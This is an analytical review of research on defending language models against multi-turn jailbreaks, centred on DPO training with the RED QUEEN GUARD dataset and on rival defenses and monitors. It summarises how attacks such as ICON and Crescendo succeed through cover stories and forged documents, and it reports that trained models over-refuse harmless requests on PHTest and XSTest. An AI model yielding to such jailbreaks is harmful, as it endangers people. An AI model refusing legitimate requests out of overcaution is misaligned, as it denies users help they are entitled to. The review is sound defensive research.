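Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses so that it comes to favour the preferred one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

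*L* = −E[ log σ( β log (π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>*w*</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>*w*</sub> | *x*)) − β log (π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>*l*</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>*l*</sub> | *x*)) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the conversation, *y*<sub>*w*</sub> the preferred reply and *y*<sub>*l*</sub> the rejected one.
- π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training.
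- β sets how much a given change in these probabilities counts.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all pairs, and log is the natural logarithm.

Before the first update, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

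Now suppose that β is 0.1 and that an update moves the log-ratio to +2 for the refusal and −3 for the harmful plan. The refusal is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the plan about a twentieth as likely. The difference inside σ, called the margin, is

0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5

and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real model would usually need many small updates to move this far. The push from each pair is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), so it weakens as the model learns. Here it drops from 0.5 to 0.378.

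The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the refusal and −6 for the other reply would also give a margin of 0.5, even though the refusal would have become less likely than before training. We also can't tell from a low loss how the model will behave in conversations outside the dataset. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *TRACE* that two models can have identical losses on a fixed set of prompts even if one stays safe at every turn of a new conversation and the other fails at every turn. Measuring how well a trained model resists attacks therefore requires testing it with attacks.

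### Results after training

Jiang and colleagues trained three Llama 3.1 models in three passes over the data, using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. They then tested the models on 5,539 attack conversations. To check for side effects, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of reasoning questions from 14 subjects, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. The table shows each score before and after training.

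| Model and training data | Attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama3.1-8B, guard only | 19.8 → 1.2 | 48.3 → 48.3 | 27.8 → 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B, guard only | 37.9 → 1.3 | 55.1 → 55.1 | 34.9 → 36.8 |
| Llama3.1-70B, guard and HH-RLHF | 37.9 → 26.0 | 55.1 → 55.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 |
| Llama3.1-405B, guard only | 50.2 → 0.1 | 64.5 → 64.2 | 32.0 → 32.1 |

The abstract gives an attack success rate below 1%, but only the 405B model achieved that. The other two models each gave harmful answers to about 70 of the 5,539 conversations, compared with about six for the 405B model. These rates are still very low, and they are believable because the judge rarely misclassifies a plain refusal as harmful help. General ability hardly changed, apart from small gains and losses on AlpacaEval.

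The 19.8% starting rate listed for Llama3.1-8B matches the rate for Llama3-8B, an older model, in the main results, which don't include Llama3.1-8B. Either the researchers trained the older model and mislabelled it, or they used the wrong starting figure, so the size of the improvement for this model is uncertain.

The starting rates also match the multi-turn averages over the full attack dataset, but the rates after training come from the 5,539 test conversations. These are about a tenth of the full 56,000, so they probably include single-turn versions, which the multi-turn averages leave out. Averaging over all four lengths would give starting rates of 35.1% for the 70B model and 43.6% for the 405B model, and the drop after training would still be very large.

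### Mixing in general safety data

The 26.0% in the table comes from a run that combined RED QUEEN GUARD with 11,512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about model responses. The combination reduced the attack's success rate on Llama3.1-70B by less than a third, while the guard alone reduced it almost to zero.

Jiang and colleagues think the mixture gave the model an unclear signal. The people who labelled HH-RLHF used their own ideas of what is harmful, so its standard varies from pair to pair, and its aims differ from those of RED QUEEN GUARD. This is plausible, but the study includes only one run with the mixture and none with HH-RLHF alone. Adding HH-RLHF may also have affected the result by changing which version of the model the researchers kept, since they chose the one with the lowest loss on part of the training set.

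Adding a common safety dataset undid most of RED QUEEN GUARD's benefit, which matters because developers normally combine many kinds of training data. This result weakens the paper's suggestion that RED QUEEN GUARD is promising for general safety training.

### What the original test left out

The test conversations used the same scenarios and categories as the training data. Jiang and colleagues describe them only as roughly 10% of the original attack data and don't say whether they excluded conversations used in training. If they drew the test set at random, about a fifth of it would also be in the training set.

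Even a fully separate test set would have closely resembled the training data. Each scenario appears in 280 training pairs, and each of the 1,400 harmful actions appears in eight on average, so a new test conversation would usually combine a scenario and an action that were both in the training data. The low success rates therefore show that the models learned to refuse requests in these scenarios, but not how they would handle a new cover story. The researchers could have tested this by training on eight of the ten roles and attacking with the other two.

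They also tried no other attack on the trained models, although they had five earlier jailbreaks to hand from their comparison with RED QUEEN.

The researchers also report no test of whether the trained models refuse too many safe requests. The attack's cover story is sometimes true, but RED QUEEN GUARD teaches a model to refuse everyone who tells it. Some honest users want advice that a model could safely give, such as whom to contact or which warning signs to take seriously. MMLU-Pro and AlpacaEval test general ability, so a model could keep its scores on both and still refuse these users. The researchers had suitable material for an over-refusal test, since the examples they used to check their judge included 100 from XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous.

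### An independent test against other attacks

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) partly filled these gaps. It is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Li, Li and colleagues, which came out two months later. Miah, Anika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the released RED QUEEN GUARD data with the original settings, then ran seven other multi-turn attacks on it. Another language model played the attacker and could usually adapt to the target's replies. Each attack had several tries at each of 120 harmful requests and counted as successful on a request if any try worked.

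The last column of the table shows how much more effort the attacker needed for each success than against the undefended model.

| Attack | No defense (%) | RED QUEEN GUARD (%) | Effort per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 30.8 | 4.3× |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 20.8 | 4.5× |
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 9.2 | 5.2× |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3 | 45.8 | 3.9× |
| ICON | 86.7 | 80.0 | 1.1× |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8 | 47.5 | 2.3× |
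| AMA | 48.3 | 28.3 | 2.0× |
| **Mean** | **74.9** | **37.5** | |

RED QUEEN GUARD halved the jailbreaks' average success rate, a good result for a dataset built around a single kind of cover story. Only one of the six existing defenses tested had a lower average. The guard even did better on average than X-Guard, which was trained on 20,000 varied multi-turn jailbreaks and 10,000 ordinary examples.

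Still, an attacker with several tries succeeded on more than a third of the requests. The ICON attack, which hides a harmful request in a forged document with an authoritative purpose, succeeded on 96 of the 120 requests with the guard and 104 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Like RED QUEEN, ICON gives the model a respectable reason to write something harmful, so it is the attack we might expect the guard to help with most. The result suggests that the model had not learned to distrust such reasons in general, though one attack is weak evidence.

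The training also made the model answer fewer harmless requests in full. On PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share answered in full fell from 93.2% to 71.1%, so the number without a full answer rose from about 140 to about 600. On XSTest, the share fell from 92.8% to 86.4%.

Some of the protection may therefore come from the model being readier to refuse anything that looks risky. But RED QUEEN GUARD must also have taught it something more useful than general caution, because the model refused even more often under a defense that simply reminded it to be responsible, and 44.0% of attacks still succeeded.

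Miah and colleagues were also promoting their own defense, TRACE, which they trained on examples from five of the seven attacks. TRACE let through 14.5% of attacks on average and answered 93.3% of the harmless requests in full. The comparison is fairest on Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, since neither defense was trained on them. TRACE let through 20.0% of Foot-in-the-Door attacks and 19.2% of AMA attacks, while RED QUEEN GUARD let through 47.5% and 28.3%.

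One of their experiments may help explain the over-refusal. They trained a version of TRACE without examples of sensitive but harmless requests, and with a simpler reward based mainly on how harmful an answer was. X-Teaming then succeeded only 0.8% of the time, but refusals on PHTest rose from 7.0% to 36.7%. The researchers made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unclear. RED QUEEN GUARD also lacks examples in which the right response is to help, and adding some would be an obvious thing to try.

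The independent test did not include the RED QUEEN ATTACK among its seven attacks, so the rate of about 1% remains unconfirmed. PHTest and XSTest use single requests, so they don't show how the model treats an honest user who tells a protective story over several turns. The researchers measured general ability only for the original model and their own versions of it, so RED QUEEN GUARD's effect on this model's general ability is unknown.

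### Do refusals from another model weaken the training?

Jiang and colleagues used Llama3.1-405B to write the refusals because they expected better-written examples to improve the training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this. They built several sets of 10,000 preference pairs from the same prompts, used DPO to train six small models on them, and tried to jailbreak the trained models.

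Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 50% of the time when the preferred responses came from a larger model and the rejected ones were its own. When both were its own, with an automatic scorer choosing the best and worst, attacks succeeded 16% of the time. Using the larger model's responses led to more successful attacks on all six models. Scores on general tasks barely differed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

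Wang and colleagues argue that responses from different models are so easy to tell apart that a model can reduce its loss by picking up differences in style, without learning much about safety. Consistent with this, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses. However, they could not identify the features responsible. Matching the responses for length, formatting or relevance made little difference or slightly raised the attack success rate.

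For Llama3.1-70B, RED QUEEN GUARD has the risky design, since it pairs the model's own harmful answers with a larger model's refusals. For the 8B model, both the harmful answers and the refusals come from other models. The 405B model was trained on its own refusals and had the lowest attack success rate, which fits the theory, but its larger size could also explain the result.

This doesn't show that RED QUEEN GUARD is badly designed. The 8B and 70B models also resisted nearly all the familiar attacks, and a shortcut based on style would be more likely to fail on unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues used single-turn attacks and models with only light safety training, so their results may not apply to the guard. A refusal looks very different from a criminal plan even when the same model writes both, so using each model's own refusals might not remove the shortcut. Training a version of the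 guard on those refusals would settle the question.

### Defenses that follow the whole conversation

Other researchers try to infer a user's intent as the conversation develops. Before each reply, Miah and colleagues' TRACE makes the model list signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority used as leverage. The model then rates both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, and chooses a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. RED QUEEN GUARD has no option for a limited answer, which is often what an honest user asking how to prevent harm needs.

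A separate model can also do the checking, which avoids retraining the one that users talk to. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, trained a small moderator on 2,177 conversations that people had labelled turn by turn. When it detects a hidden purpose, it adds a warning to the user's message. This reduced the average success rate of three attacks on GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%. Almost all of the reduction came from two of the attacks, and the third, X-Teaming, still succeeded 90% of the time. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 91.3% to 87.2%.

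*THRD* (2026) describes a defense that needs no training. One component judges the intent of the conversation so far. A second judges the model's answers in certain cases, such as when the risk looks moderate or the conversation has reached a late stage. It runs only after the user has received the answer, and its verdict affects the next turn. That could work against an attacker who collects harmful details bit by bit. In a RED QUEEN attack, however, the attacker asks for everything in the last message, so a verdict on the answer would come too late, and the defense would depend on the first component judging the user's intent correctly beforehand.

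*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) checks intent, context and consistency separately before the model answers, and any one check can block the request. It treats the context as unproven, which is a suitable defense against an attack that relies on an unverified role. A final check can also block a harmful answer.

Checking each answer before the user sees it may be the most promising defence against RED QUEEN, because honest and dishonest users can send identical messages. *One Turn Too Late* introduces TurnGate, a monitor that looks for the earliest point at which the next answer, combined with what the user already has, would enable harm. It was trained on attacks paired with similar harmless conversations, and it outperformed earlier monitors while rarely refusing legitimate requests. With such a monitor, a worried teacher could discuss a pupil's behaviour at length, and the monitor would intervene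 only if the next answer amounted to a usable plan.
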